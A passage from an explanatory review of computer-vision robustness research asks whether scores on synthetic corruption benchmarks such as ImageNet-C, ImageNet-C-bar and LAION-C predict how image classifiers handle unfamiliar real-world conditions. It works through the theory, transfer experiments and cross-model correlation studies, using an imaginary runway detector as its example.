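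Removing the overlap is not enough. Fang and colleagues show that, for standard fully connected networks and with no further restriction on the unfamiliar images, a suitable network exists if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but one method that works for a finite set is to store every training image, accept exact matches and flag everything else. This method never accepts an unfamiliar image, but it also flags every familiar image it has not stored, so its guarantee is useless until the training set is comparable in size to the set of all possible pictures.

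The prospects for detecting unfamiliar images are better if they clearly differ from familiar ones. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) distinguish whether a method can always succeed with enough training images from whether developers can know in advance how many it needs.

| Assumption | Can a method always succeed eventually? | Is the number of images known in advance? |
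|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of at least a fixed distance | Yes | Yes, if the familiar images lie in a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and the familiar or the unfamiliar images have a smoothly varying density | Yes | Yes, under the same limit |
| No overlap, and the familiar images have a density and fill a region without dents or holes | Yes | No |

If a gap between familiar and unfamiliar images is guaranteed, a detector can simply accept an image that is closer to some training image than the width of the gap, and flag it otherwise. This can still require an enormous number of training images, because almost every familiar image must be close to one of them, and a small grey-scale picture has 307,200 pixels that can vary. Developers can instead measure distances between a network's internal summaries of the images, which contain far fewer numbers. But then the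 gap must exist in those summaries, and a network might produce much the same summary for a river with two bridges as for a runway.

These theorems offer little help with the imaginary landing. Fang and colleagues would count a wet runway as a runway, so their ideal system would have to recognise it, not flag it. Garov and Chaudhuri ignore class labels, so in their setting the wet runway could count as unfamiliar, but it probably looks too much like a dry one for the gap to exist. Fang and colleagues leave such near cases open and warn against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same conclusion for a measure that does not depend on where developers set the alarm threshold.

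### Regularities that could help

Some theorems show that a learner can generalize well beyond its data, but they require strong assumptions about what it is learning. *Into the danger zone* (2026) studies holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that their values in one small region determine them everywhere they are defined. It proves that estimates of these functions can converge to the truth well outside the training region, at rates that depend on how smooth the function is and how far the new inputs extend. The method in the proofs needs an estimate of where the new inputs will lie, but the method in the numerical tests does not.

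Extrapolation of this kind can magnify small errors. If a degree-10 polynomial is off by at most 0.001 everywhere between −1 and 1, it can be off by as much as 7.6 at 1.5. Smoothness might justify predicting a detector's error rate in slightly thicker fog from its error rates in several thinner fogs. But it gives no obvious way to predict the error rate in glare from those in fog, because nobody has defined a scale on which glare is a little further along than fog.

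Trained networks may have more useful regularities than the counterexample g, because they use the same weights for every image and can't handle each one separately as g does. A network that copes with fog because it relies on the outline of a runway instead of fine texture may also cope with frost, but one that has only learned to remove one kind of haze may not. Both could get the same score on fog, and the theorems don't show which kind ordinary training tends to produce. Researchers can find out by training networks on some corruptions, testing them on others, and checking whether the benefit depends on how similar the corruptions look.

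## Controlled experiments: models tested on corruptions they had not met

### Training on one corruption and testing on another

The most direct way to find out whether robustness carries over is to train a network on one kind of damage and test it on another. Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) did this with blur in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*. They took VGG-16, a classifier trained on mostly sharp photographs, and trained it for three more passes through the same images with some of them blurred. Defocus blur spreads each point of light into a disc, horizontal motion smears it into a straight streak, and camera shake smears it along a random curve.

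The table gives top-5 accuracy, the percentage of images for which the correct label is among the network's five best guesses.

| Test images | No extra training | Extra training on sharp and strongly defocused images | Extra training on sharp and shaken images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9% | 91.0% | 90.6% |
| Moderate defocus | 81.5% | 85.4% | 87.8% |
| Strong defocus | 61.0% | 87.9% | 82.4% |
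| Camera shake | 69.0% | 79.6% | 88.8% |
| Horizontal motion | 83.3% | 80.6% | 88.5% |

Robustness to one kind of blur carried over only partly to others. Training on strong defocus raised accuracy on camera shake by 10.6 points, about half the gain from training on camera shake itself, and lowered accuracy on horizontal motion. Training on camera shake helped with every kind of blur, probably because its random curves vary and some presumably resemble a streak or a small disc. A network trained only on strongly defocused images reached just 16.1% accuracy on sharp photographs.

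*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) found almost no transfer between two kinds of noise. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount up to a limit. The experiment used ImageNet pictures sorted into 16 everyday categories, so guessing gives about 6% accuracy. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people, but a network trained on either one was close to guessing on the other.

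The researchers then trained networks on eight distortions at once, leaving out one of the two types of noise. These networks did well on all eight, so they had enough capacity to learn many distortions together. On the noise left out of training, their accuracy was only 11% to 14%, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on it. This failure on a similar distortion is more striking because networks trained on a single distortion beat people at recognising pictures with that distortion.

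Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, had much more success with noise. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, adding Gaussian noise to half of the images. Its accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1% on the 12 ImageNet-C corruptions that are not noise, and hardly changed on clean images.

The benefit varied widely by corruption. Accuracy rose by about 11 points on glass blur, 10 on pixelation and 9 on JPEG compression, but it did not change on contrast or brightness and fell by about two points on fog. The best training noise was stronger than any Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. The researchers chose its strength from a small set of candidates by comparing scores on ImageNet-C, so the 12 corruptions had some influence on training, though probably not much.

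Noise training may have worked here and failed in the earlier experiment because, as Rusak and colleagues point out, Geirhos and colleagues used far stronger noise. Rusak and colleagues also started from a trained network and kept half of the images clean, while Geirhos and colleagues trained from scratch. No experiment has completely separated these explanations, but the one based on noise strength fits well with some later results.

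### Coarse and fine detail

The scale of detail that each corruption affects partly explains why the benefit is uneven. Any picture can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Broad, low-frequency waves represent gradual changes, such as the sky brightening towards the horizon, and fine, high-frequency waves represent small details, such as the texture of grass. In natural photographs, most of the energy is at low frequencies.

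Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured how much of the change made by a corruption is fine detail:

High-frequency share = ‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²

X is the original picture and C(X) is the corrupted one, so C(X) − X is what the corruption changed. H is a filter that keeps only the high frequencies, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values. Noise has a high share because it changes each pixel independently. Fog and loss of contrast have a low share because they mostly change the broad pattern of light and dark.

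A network trained on images with added noise learns to ignore fine detail and rely on the broad pattern. This should improve accuracy on corruptions that damage fine detail and reduce it on those that damage the broad pattern. The table shows the accuracy of networks trained in several ways on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | AutoAugment | All the other corruptions |
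|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 54% | 83% | 86% | 90% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 76% | 85% |
| Pixelation | 73% | 90% | 71% | 94% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 95% | 91% |
| Contrast | 82% | 57% | 95% | 90% |

As predicted, noise training raised average accuracy over all the corruptions from 77% to 83%, but it nearly tripled the errors on fog and more than doubled those on contrast. mCE, which is measured relative to the ordinary network, therefore improved only from 100 to 98. AutoAugment, a varied mix of changes to shape and colour, did better, with an average accuracy of 86%. Its designers had tuned it for accuracy on clean pictures, and Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast changes because the test includes them.

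Training against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to mislead a network, can have an even more lopsided effect. Rusak and colleagues tested a ResNet-152 that was trained this way and also had an extra denoising layer. It classified 4.6% of foggy images correctly, compared with 49.1% for an ordinary ResNet-152, although it did slightly better on snow and pixelation. Testing only on snow would have missed the failure on fog.

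Frequencies do not explain everything, however, because training on one corruption can hurt accuracy on another with the same mix of frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise made to match the frequencies of ImageNet-C's fog, and accuracy fell from 96% to 91% in the lightest fog and from 74% to 46% in the thickest. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore fine detail but not the broad pattern, which it needs to recognise the subject.

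The last column of the table comes from the same kind of test that Geirhos and colleagues used. Each row has its own network, trained on all the available corruptions except the one in that row. This time the networks did well on the corruption they had not met. Accuracy was 90% even on impulse noise, which is much the same as salt-and-pepper noise. The milder noise in this study is a plausible reason for the better result, though the pictures and networks also differed.

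Most of the omitted corruptions also closely resembled others in the training set. A network trained without impulse noise had still trained on shot noise and speckle noise, and one trained without Gaussian blur had still trained on defocus blur. Fog resembles fewer of the other corruptions, and accuracy on it rose by only 0.6 points. Leaving one corruption out of a list is therefore a weak test of how a network will handle a corruption unlike any on the list.

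### Measuring how alike two corruptions are

Researchers need a measure of similarity to study this properly. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) provides one for comparing corruptions with augmentations, the changes that developers make to training images. It starts with the puzzle of why networks trained on shifted and otherwise reshaped pictures became better at recognising pictures with motion blur, though no training picture had motion blur. The training method laid several altered copies of a picture over one another, which looks like blur when the copies are slightly out of line.

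The measure starts with an ordinary classifier that has trained without any of the changes under study. Its last hidden layer turns a picture x into a list of numbers, f̂(x), which summarises what the network has found in it. To describe a change t, such as a particular blur, the researchers apply it to many pictures and average the difference it makes:

f(t) = average over x of [f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x)]

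Two changes are similar if they move the network's summary in a similar direction by a similar amount, even if their code has nothing in common. The minimal sample distance (MSD) between a training scheme a and a corruption c is then:

MSD(a, c) = min over i of ‖f(aᵢ) − f̄(c)‖

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are random examples of the changes the scheme makes, and f̄(c) is the average of f over random examples of the corruption. The experiment used 100,000 examples of each scheme, 100 of each corruption and 100 pictures.

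Suppose the summaries have only two numbers and a corruption sits at (3, 4). A broad scheme produces changes at (3, 3), (−3, 0) and (0, −6), and a narrow one at (2, 2), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The broad scheme has the lower MSD because its nearest example is 1 unit from the corruption, while the narrow scheme's is 2.2 units away. But the broad scheme's average position is further from the corruption, at 5.8 units instead of 3.6.

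The nearest example matters more than the average because networks can learn from rare cases. In one experiment, Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. As they gradually reduced the share of impulse noise in the training mixture, the distance between the averages grew steadily, but the error rate and MSD stayed low until that share was almost zero.

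For the main experiment, they used every subset of nine basic changes, five to shape and four to colour, as a training scheme, which gave 2⁹ = 512 schemes. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with each scheme and compared its MSD to each of the 15 corruptions with its error rate on that corruption. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is r calculated from the networks' ranks instead of their scores.

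The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, so networks whose training included something similar to a corruption usually made fewer errors on it. The correlation was highest for impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86). The three exceptions were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). Mintun and colleagues suspect that their measure represents brightness poorly because brightness already varies so much between pictures.

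A scheme with more kinds of change is more likely to include one close to any given corruption, and it may also produce a better network for other reasons. Part of the correlation could therefore reflect variety rather than similarity to the test corruptions. Another of their experiments gives some evidence against this. They trained networks on fixed sets of changes from AugMix, a method that blends several chains of simple alterations. About 1,000 random changes worked as well as the millions that AugMix normally produces. About 100 changes worked slightly better when they were the ones most similar to the test corruptions, but training on the least similar ones lowered accuracy by around 5 points.

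This evidence suggests that a network doesn't need to be trained on the exact corruption it will face, but that training on something that affects its internal summaries in much the same way helps a great deal. But as with the distance in the theoretical bound, developers can't calculate MSD without examples of the new condition.

### A second list, chosen to be different

If training methods do well on ImageNet-C because they resemble its corruptions, they should do worse on corruptions they don't resemble. To test this, Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions, including warps, blurs, noises and colour changes, at ten strengths each. They sampled 100,000 suites of ten corruptions and kept only those on which an ordinary network had nearly the same error rate as on ImageNet-C. They then selected the ten corruptions that contributed most to a suite's distance from ImageNet-C.

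The resulting set, ImageNet-C-bar, includes concentric waves, sparkles, a checkerboard that blocks out parts of the picture, and the distortion of light passing through rippling water. The researchers fixed the selection procedure before looking at how the training methods performed, so they did not pick corruptions to make any particular method do badly.

An ordinary ResNet-50 had an error rate of 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on the new suite. The table shows how many percentage points each training method cut from those rates. The share of the improvement that carried over to the new suite is calculated from the published error rates.

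| Method | What it adds to training | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | A varied mix of changes to shape and colour | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| AugMix | Blended chains of simple changes | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| DeepAugment | Changes to a network's internal version of the picture | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | Both of these | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |
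| Adversarial noise training | Noise that a second network designs to cause errors | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | Pictures in altered artistic styles | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | Gaussian noise in square patches | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |

Every method lost part of its advantage, keeping slightly less than half on average. Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of its advantage. The noise it adds is very similar to ImageNet-C's three noise corruptions and, less obviously, to that suite's glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels. Patch Gaussian beat AutoAugment by 5.7 points on ImageNet-C, but AutoAugment was 0.9 points better on the new suite.

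The seven methods and ordinary training form 28 pairs, and in 24 of them the one that does better on the old suite also does better on the new one. One of the four reversals, between AutoAugment and Stylized-ImageNet, rests on a difference of 0.1 points. So the ranking claim holds up fairly well in this experiment, even with corruptions chosen to be unlike the old ones, but the sizes of the improvements carry over much less reliably.

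Mintun and colleagues checked whether the new corruptions were simply harder for any good network, using five models whose robustness comes mainly from other things, such as their design or the amount of training data.

| Model | Error rate on ImageNet-C | Error rate on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, trained on loosely labelled images | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55.7% | 53.4% |
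| EfficientNet-B0 with Noisy Student training | 52.1% | 52.2% |
| ViT-S | 44.5% | 41.1% |
| ResNeSt-50 | 44.4% | 41.6% |

Three of the five models did better on the new suite, and the other two did only slightly worse. This is good evidence that the losses in the first table came from a mismatch between training and test. It also gives some support to the ranking claim for models not trained on anything like the test, although five models is a very small sample.

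Much of the remaining improvement on the new suite came from a few corruptions, a weakness of any short list. Without the checkerboard and one type of noise, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had error rates of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% for ordinary training. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix lowered the error rate by 31 points on one wave-like noise but by only about two on one of the sparkle effects.

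Mintun and colleagues conclude that developers need tuning corruptions that are truly unlike the test corruptions, just as they need separate tuning and test images. They say that ImageNet-C's four extra tuning corruptions are too similar to its 15 test corruptions for this purpose. One of the four is speckle noise, which *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* describes as noise that tends to be larger where a pixel is brighter.

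Rusak and colleagues' results with speckle noise illustrate the problem. Training on speckle noise, which is allowed because it is not one of the test corruptions, raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 46.4%. About three-quarters of that improvement came from the three noise corruptions in the test. Accuracy on fog and brightness did not change.

Mintun and colleagues suggest glare as an example of an important corruption that could defeat a driving system with good benchmark scores.

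### Models that have already seen the list

All these experiments rely on researchers knowing what a model was trained on. That was a reasonable assumption when most classifiers learned only from ImageNet's fairly clean photographs, but many newer models learn from enormous collections of web images, such as LAION-400M. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched that collection for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related ideas, and easily found noisy, blurred, snowy and heavily compressed pictures.

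ImageNet-C no longer tests how a model handles unfamiliar conditions if the model has trained on such a collection. A good score might mean that the model copes well with corruptions it has not met, or that it saw thousands of blurred images in training. The suite can still show whether the model handles blur, which may be all some users need to know. It also still tests unfamiliar conditions for a small specialised model, such as a runway detector trained only on clean computer-generated images.

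Li and colleagues therefore designed six distortions that they hoped would be rare even on the web. They applied each at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet pictures in 16 broad categories, producing about 131,000 test images. They tested 58 vision models on these images, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset. They also ran a laboratory experiment in which 19 people made 11,400 judgements. The participants saw each picture for two and a half seconds and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

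The table shows accuracy averaged over the five strengths. The last two columns are for ViT-Huge, a large model trained on web images, before and after further training on the distortions.

| Distortion | What it does | Best person | Best model | ViT-Huge before | ViT-Huge after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 58.0% | 53.6% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
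| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short bent lines | 55.3% | 58.2% | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | Displaces strips of the picture and its colours | 78.7% | 78.2% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Lightens and darkens alternate squares | 63.4% | 98.6% | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with circles, stars and squares | 40.4% | 81.0% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | Covers it with patches from other pictures | 35.7% | 53.4% | 24.6% | 67.4% |

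The further training shows that most of the pictures still contained enough information for a correct answer. Averaged over the six distortions, ViT-Huge's accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, so lack of practice accounted for about 30 points of its errors. On undistorted pictures it was right more than 99% of the time both before and after. (An appendix to the paper gives quite different starting figures for shapes and stickers, so those two rows are less certain than the others.)

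### How new are the new distortions?

Li and colleagues offer three reasons to think that their distortions are less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C's. One is their search for examples. Another is that LAION-C is harder. Many models reach similar, high scores on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C, but their scores vary widely on LAION-C. However, this difficulty may not be due to unfamiliarity, because a picture can be hard simply because little of it is left. At the highest strength, the stickers hide about 92% of the object and the shapes about 93%.

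The remaining reason is a measurement called the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It compares two sets of images by the average and spread of a network's internal summaries of them, and identical sets have a distance of zero. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. LAION-C therefore looks less like the web as a whole than ImageNet-C does, but the web could still contain similar pictures.

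That gap matters because, in the mixture experiment by Mintun and colleagues, a tiny share of similar training images was enough to keep the error rate low. Photo mosaics and glitch art are established styles, so a collection of hundreds of millions of images very probably includes some. If so, LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C to models trained on that collection, but not entirely new. The nearest training images would be a better guide to familiarity than the average, but finding them in such a large collection takes much more work.

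On a pessimistic reading, high ImageNet-C scores no longer showed how web-trained models handle unfamiliar images. ViT-Huge lost more than 40 points of accuracy on distortions outside ImageNet-C, and training on those distortions recovered most of the loss. Its developers could not have predicted the loss or the recovery from its accuracy on ImageNet-C corruptions such as blur and snow.

On an optimistic reading, the best models have become much better at handling unfamiliar distortions. EVA-G, the top model, averaged 67.5% across the six distortions, while a standard ResNet-50 averaged 19.9%. The average person scored 47.0%, and taking the best person's score on each distortion gives an average of 55.2%. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues found that people clearly outperformed networks on most unfamiliar distortions, so the change is large even if a few web images helped the newer models somewhat.

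The comparison with people has its own limits. Each participant worked with two of the distortions, so only about six people saw each distortion, and a larger group would probably have included someone better. The models may also succeed in ways that don't carry over to other settings. Li and colleagues suspect that some models recognise a heavily covered object from the bits of background still showing. Boats are usually on water and runways beside taxiways, but a detector that relies on the taxiway could fail at a small airfield without one.

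The models also make different mistakes from people. Error consistency measures this: it is 1 if two observers fail on exactly the same pictures and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. Between people and models it was mostly below 0.45. Someone who approves a model because it outperforms people on the test pictures therefore can't assume it will be safe wherever a person would be.

A comparison of 40 models that had reached at least 60% on ImageNet-C tests the ranking claim. Kendall's tau was 0.66. This is the share of model pairs in the same order on both tests minus the share in the opposite order, so if there were no ties, 83% of pairs kept their order. That is close to the 24 out of 28 pairs on ImageNet-C-bar, although the models and distortions were quite different. A better score on the old list is therefore a reason to prefer one model to another, but roughly one choice in six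 would be wrong on the new list.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which averaged 54.1% and 50.2%, date from 2024, and newer models would probably do better. Comparing them fairly will be difficult because Li and colleagues published their dataset openly, and web collections made since then may include its pictures, even though they asked developers not to train on it. Larger models still need testing, since Saxena and colleagues found in 2026 that robustness did not simply follow the number of parameters in a vision-language model.

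Easy questions can also make a model look robust. Sui and colleagues note that general question sets include many items whose answers hardly change under any corruption or between models. A high score on corrupted versions of such a set is weak evidence of robustness, whatever the model was trained on.

### Choosing which pictures to test for real

Synthetic corruptions may also have a less demanding use. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, used them to predict which pictures a model would get wrong after the pictures were rephotographed from a screen or a paper print. Rephotographing introduces real changes in lighting and camera settings, but it takes far more work than generating corruptions with a program.

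For each of 44 classifiers, the researchers took pictures that the model classified correctly when clean. They applied nine corruptions at two severities and, for each picture, averaged the probability the model assigned to the correct class. They then picked the 20% of pictures with the lowest averages to test first. A random 20% would contain about 20% of the failures.

| How the riskiest 20% were chosen | Failures found, screen | Failures found, print |
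|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the clean picture | 58% | 36% |
| Average over milder, natural-looking changes | 60% | 37% |
| Average over synthetic corruptions | 67% | 45% |

These figures are for mild conditions, in which the models were right at least 40% of the time on average. The corruptions clearly help, to some extent, to predict failures that none of them imitates exactly. The predictions got worse when Wei and colleagues swapped the scores between pictures of the same class, so the scores reflect how difficult individual pictures are, not just how difficult their classes are.

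The clean pictures alone provided much of the predictive power, and the corruptions added about nine points. The developers of a runway detector could use the same method to decide which recorded approaches to repeat in a real aircraft. They would save many flights, but they should not treat the remaining approaches as safe, because even the best method left a third of the failures from screens and more than half of those from prints outside the riskiest fifth of pictures.

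## Comparisons across many models: do synthetic scores predict real-world scores?

Researchers can also correlate existing models' scores on synthetic shifts with their scores on natural shifts. This method requires no new training and can cover hundreds of models. Its main weakness is that the models differ in design, size and training data all at once, so a correlation does not explain why some of them do well on both tests.

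Any correlation between synthetic and real-world scores may arise simply because a network that is better at recognising things in clean photographs is usually better in noisy and foggy ones too. A corruption suite could then rank models correctly without adding any information to an ordinary test.

### Effective robustness

To deal with this, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compare each model with what its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect. In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% on ordinary images to 75% under a shift, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate under the shift, but it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5. Effective robustness is:

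ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁(f) is the accuracy of model f on ordinary images, and acc₂(f) is its accuracy under the shift. The function β(x) gives the typical accuracy under the shift for standard models with accuracy x on ordinary images. Taori and colleagues estimate β by converting each accuracy p to ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and then fitting a straight line to the converted accuracies of standard models.

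Suppose standard models with 80% accuracy on ordinary images typically get 68% under the shift, and those with 90% typically get 80%. The first model in the example then has an effective robustness of 75 − 68 = +7 points, and the second has 76 − 80 = −4 points.

A model's effective robustness can rise just because the model gets worse on ordinary images, so the study also reports relative robustness, which is a modified model's accuracy on the shifted images minus the original model's. For example, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames, but the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than an ordinary ResNet-50.

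### 204 models in 213 conditions

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions, including 38 kinds of corruption and seven natural shifts. The natural shifts include ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows objects at odd angles and against varied backgrounds.

For the 78 standard models, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (r² = 1.00 after rounding) and accuracy on ObjectNet slightly less well (r² = 0.95).

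The corruption scores added little to this. Among the other models, which had some robustness technique or extra training data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, then of two models, the one with more effective robustness to corruptions also has more on ImageNetV2 about 58% of the time. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

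No single corruption consistently predicted robustness to the natural shifts, although some predicted it better than the average over all corruptions. Robustness to brightness changes and Gaussian blur, for example, correlated relatively well with robustness to shifts between datasets. However, models trained on either corruption had no substantial effective robustness to those shifts, so a developer could not exploit the correlation by training on these corruptions.

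This is strong evidence against a demanding form of the ranking claim, in which the list must reveal something beyond ordinary accuracy. But such an effect would be hard to detect on ImageNetV2. Its pictures are ordinary photographs with no added fog or noise, and even the models trained on large amounts of extra data gained only a point or two of effective robustness. With 10,000 test images, chance alone can move a model's accuracy by about half a point, which would weaken any correlation. The shift itself may also be smaller than it looks. By a later estimate, correcting for a statistical bias in the image selection would shrink the drop in accuracy from 11–14% to 3.6%.

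The main exception to the poor results was training on larger and more varied data. A network trained on 11,000 classes instead of 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points on ImageNetV2, and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5. But a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had −0.23, so quantity alone was not enough. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on random fractions of ImageNet, as small as 1/32, which changed accuracy but not effective robustness.

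Training on more data may improve results partly because the data includes images similar to the test images. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) cites 2025 work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that the apparent success of large models on new kinds of image is often an illusion for this reason.

### Real blur, artistic renditions and French shops

Also in 2020, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and compared errors on them with errors on ImageNet-C's four blurs. They also built ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 images of paintings, toys, tattoos, origami figures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. The table gives error rates for some of their models, with ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes in the last column.

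| Model | Synthetic blur | Real blur | ImageNet-R | Ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65% | 58.7% | 63.9% | 7.9% |
| with about ten times more labelled data | 59% | 54.8% | 62.8% | 7.0% |
| with pictures in altered artistic styles | 61% | 56.7% | 58.5% | 8.9% |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% | 53.2% | 8.0% |
| with adversarial training | 74% | 71.6% | 68.6% | 25.1% |
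| ResNet-152 | 58% | 54.3% | 58.7% | 6.8% |

The models ranked very similarly on synthetic and real blur. The full comparison has ten models, and in 41 of the 45 possible pairs, the model with fewer errors on synthetic blur also had fewer on real blur. The correlation between the two error rates is 0.87, or 0.94 without the adversarially trained model, which did far worse than the rest on both.

Synthetic scores predicted the size of improvements less well. DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error rate by 20 points on synthetic blur but by only 7 on real blur. The synthetic test overestimated the plain ResNet-50's error rate on real blur and underestimated the best model's. These results therefore support the claim that synthetic scores predict how models rank on real images when the shift is already on the list, but not the claim that they predict the error rates themselves.

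Artistic renditions are a more interesting test because nothing in ImageNet-C resembles origami. DeepAugment and AugMix cut the error rate on renditions by almost 11 points. Extra labelled data improved a ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 65.8 but lowered its error rate on renditions by only 1.1 points. Training on altered artistic styles improved mCE less, to 69.3, but lowered the rendition error rate by 5.4 points, so choosing between these two methods by mCE would give the worse one for renditions.

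Much larger gains on the renditions in ImageNet-R are hard to interpret. Training on a billion Instagram pictures cut a larger network's error rate from 57.5% to 24.2%, but Instagram contains many drawings and paintings. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that they cannot tell whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for that network.

On other natural shifts, the same techniques hardly helped. The researchers trained networks to identify the type of business from pictures of North American shopfronts. The error rate was 27.2% on similar pictures and 56.7% on shopfronts in France. DeepAugment, which had done well on corruptions, raised the French error rate to 59.1%, and AugMix lowered it only to 55.4%. French shops differ in architecture and design, and distorting the texture of North American shopfronts doesn't reproduce those differences. In a similar test on photographs of clothes, which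 varied the size of the item, the viewpoint and how much of the item was hidden, no technique helped much beyond its effect on ordinary performance.

The choice of natural shift can change which of two techniques works better. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Extra labelled data raised accuracy on these photographs from 2.2% to 11.4%, while DeepAugment combined with AugMix raised it only to 3.9%. On artistic renditions, the combination did much better than the extra data.

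The results also depend on how one measures robustness. Of the ten models, the adversarially trained network made the most errors on renditions, but its accuracy also dropped the least from its ordinary level, so it would rank first by that measure. Its drop was 43.5 points, compared with 45.2 for DeepAugment and AugMix and 56.0 for the plain ResNet-50.

Taori and colleagues also analysed ImageNet-R, and their results largely agree. DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on it. The two papers therefore disagree less about facts than about which natural shifts should count. Robustness to corruptions carried over to blur and artistic renditions, but mostly not to new photographs of ordinary scenes.

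### Which lists predict best?

Perhaps some lists of corruptions predict natural shifts better than others. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, looked for the features of a good list. They started with 40 corruptions and measured how far training on one helps with another. For two corruptions c₁ and c₂, they trained one network on each and a standard network on neither. The overlapping score is:

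O = max{0, ½·[(R₂(m₁) − R₂(s)) / (R₂(m₂) − R₂(s)) + (R₁(m₂) − R₁(s)) / (R₁(m₁) − R₁(s))]}

Here m₁ and m₂ are the networks trained on c₁ and c₂, and s is the standard network. R₂(m₁) is the accuracy of m₁ on images with corruption c₂, divided by its accuracy on clean images. Each fraction compares the benefit of training on the other corruption with the benefit of training on the corruption being tested.

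For example, suppose the standard network keeps 50% of its accuracy under c₂, the network trained on c₁ keeps 60%, and the one trained on c₂ keeps 70%. The first fraction is 10/20, or 0.5. If the second fraction is 0.3, the overlapping score is 0.4.

Laugros and colleagues then grouped corruptions with similar patterns of overlap with all the others. This gave six categories: spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts, colour distortions and a mixed group. To check the grouping, they measured how much accuracy 21 other models lost under each corruption. The average correlation between two corruptions was 0.67 within a category and 0.10 between categories.

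Of two models, the one that loses less accuracy on a listed corruption also loses less on a new corruption from the same category about 73% of the time. If the new corruption comes from another category, this falls to about 53%. These figures are some of the most direct evidence on the ranking claim.

Such a low correlation seems to conflict with the results on ImageNet-C-bar and LAION-C, where more than 80% of pairs of models kept their order on an unfamiliar list. Part of the explanation is that those tests compared whole lists, and averaging brings out whatever the corruptions have in common. Suppose every pair of corruptions has a correlation of 0.10. The average over a list of n corruptions then has a variance of v = (1 + 0.10·(n − 1))/n, if each corruption's scores have a variance of 1. For n = 15, v is 0.16, and:

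Correlation between two lists of 15 = 0.10/v = 0.63

Correlation between a list of 15 and one new corruption = 0.10/√v = 0.25

A good score on one long list can therefore be a fair guide to a model's average score on another, but a poor guide to its score on any single condition in that list. The imaginary landing involves one particular condition, so the lower figure is more relevant.

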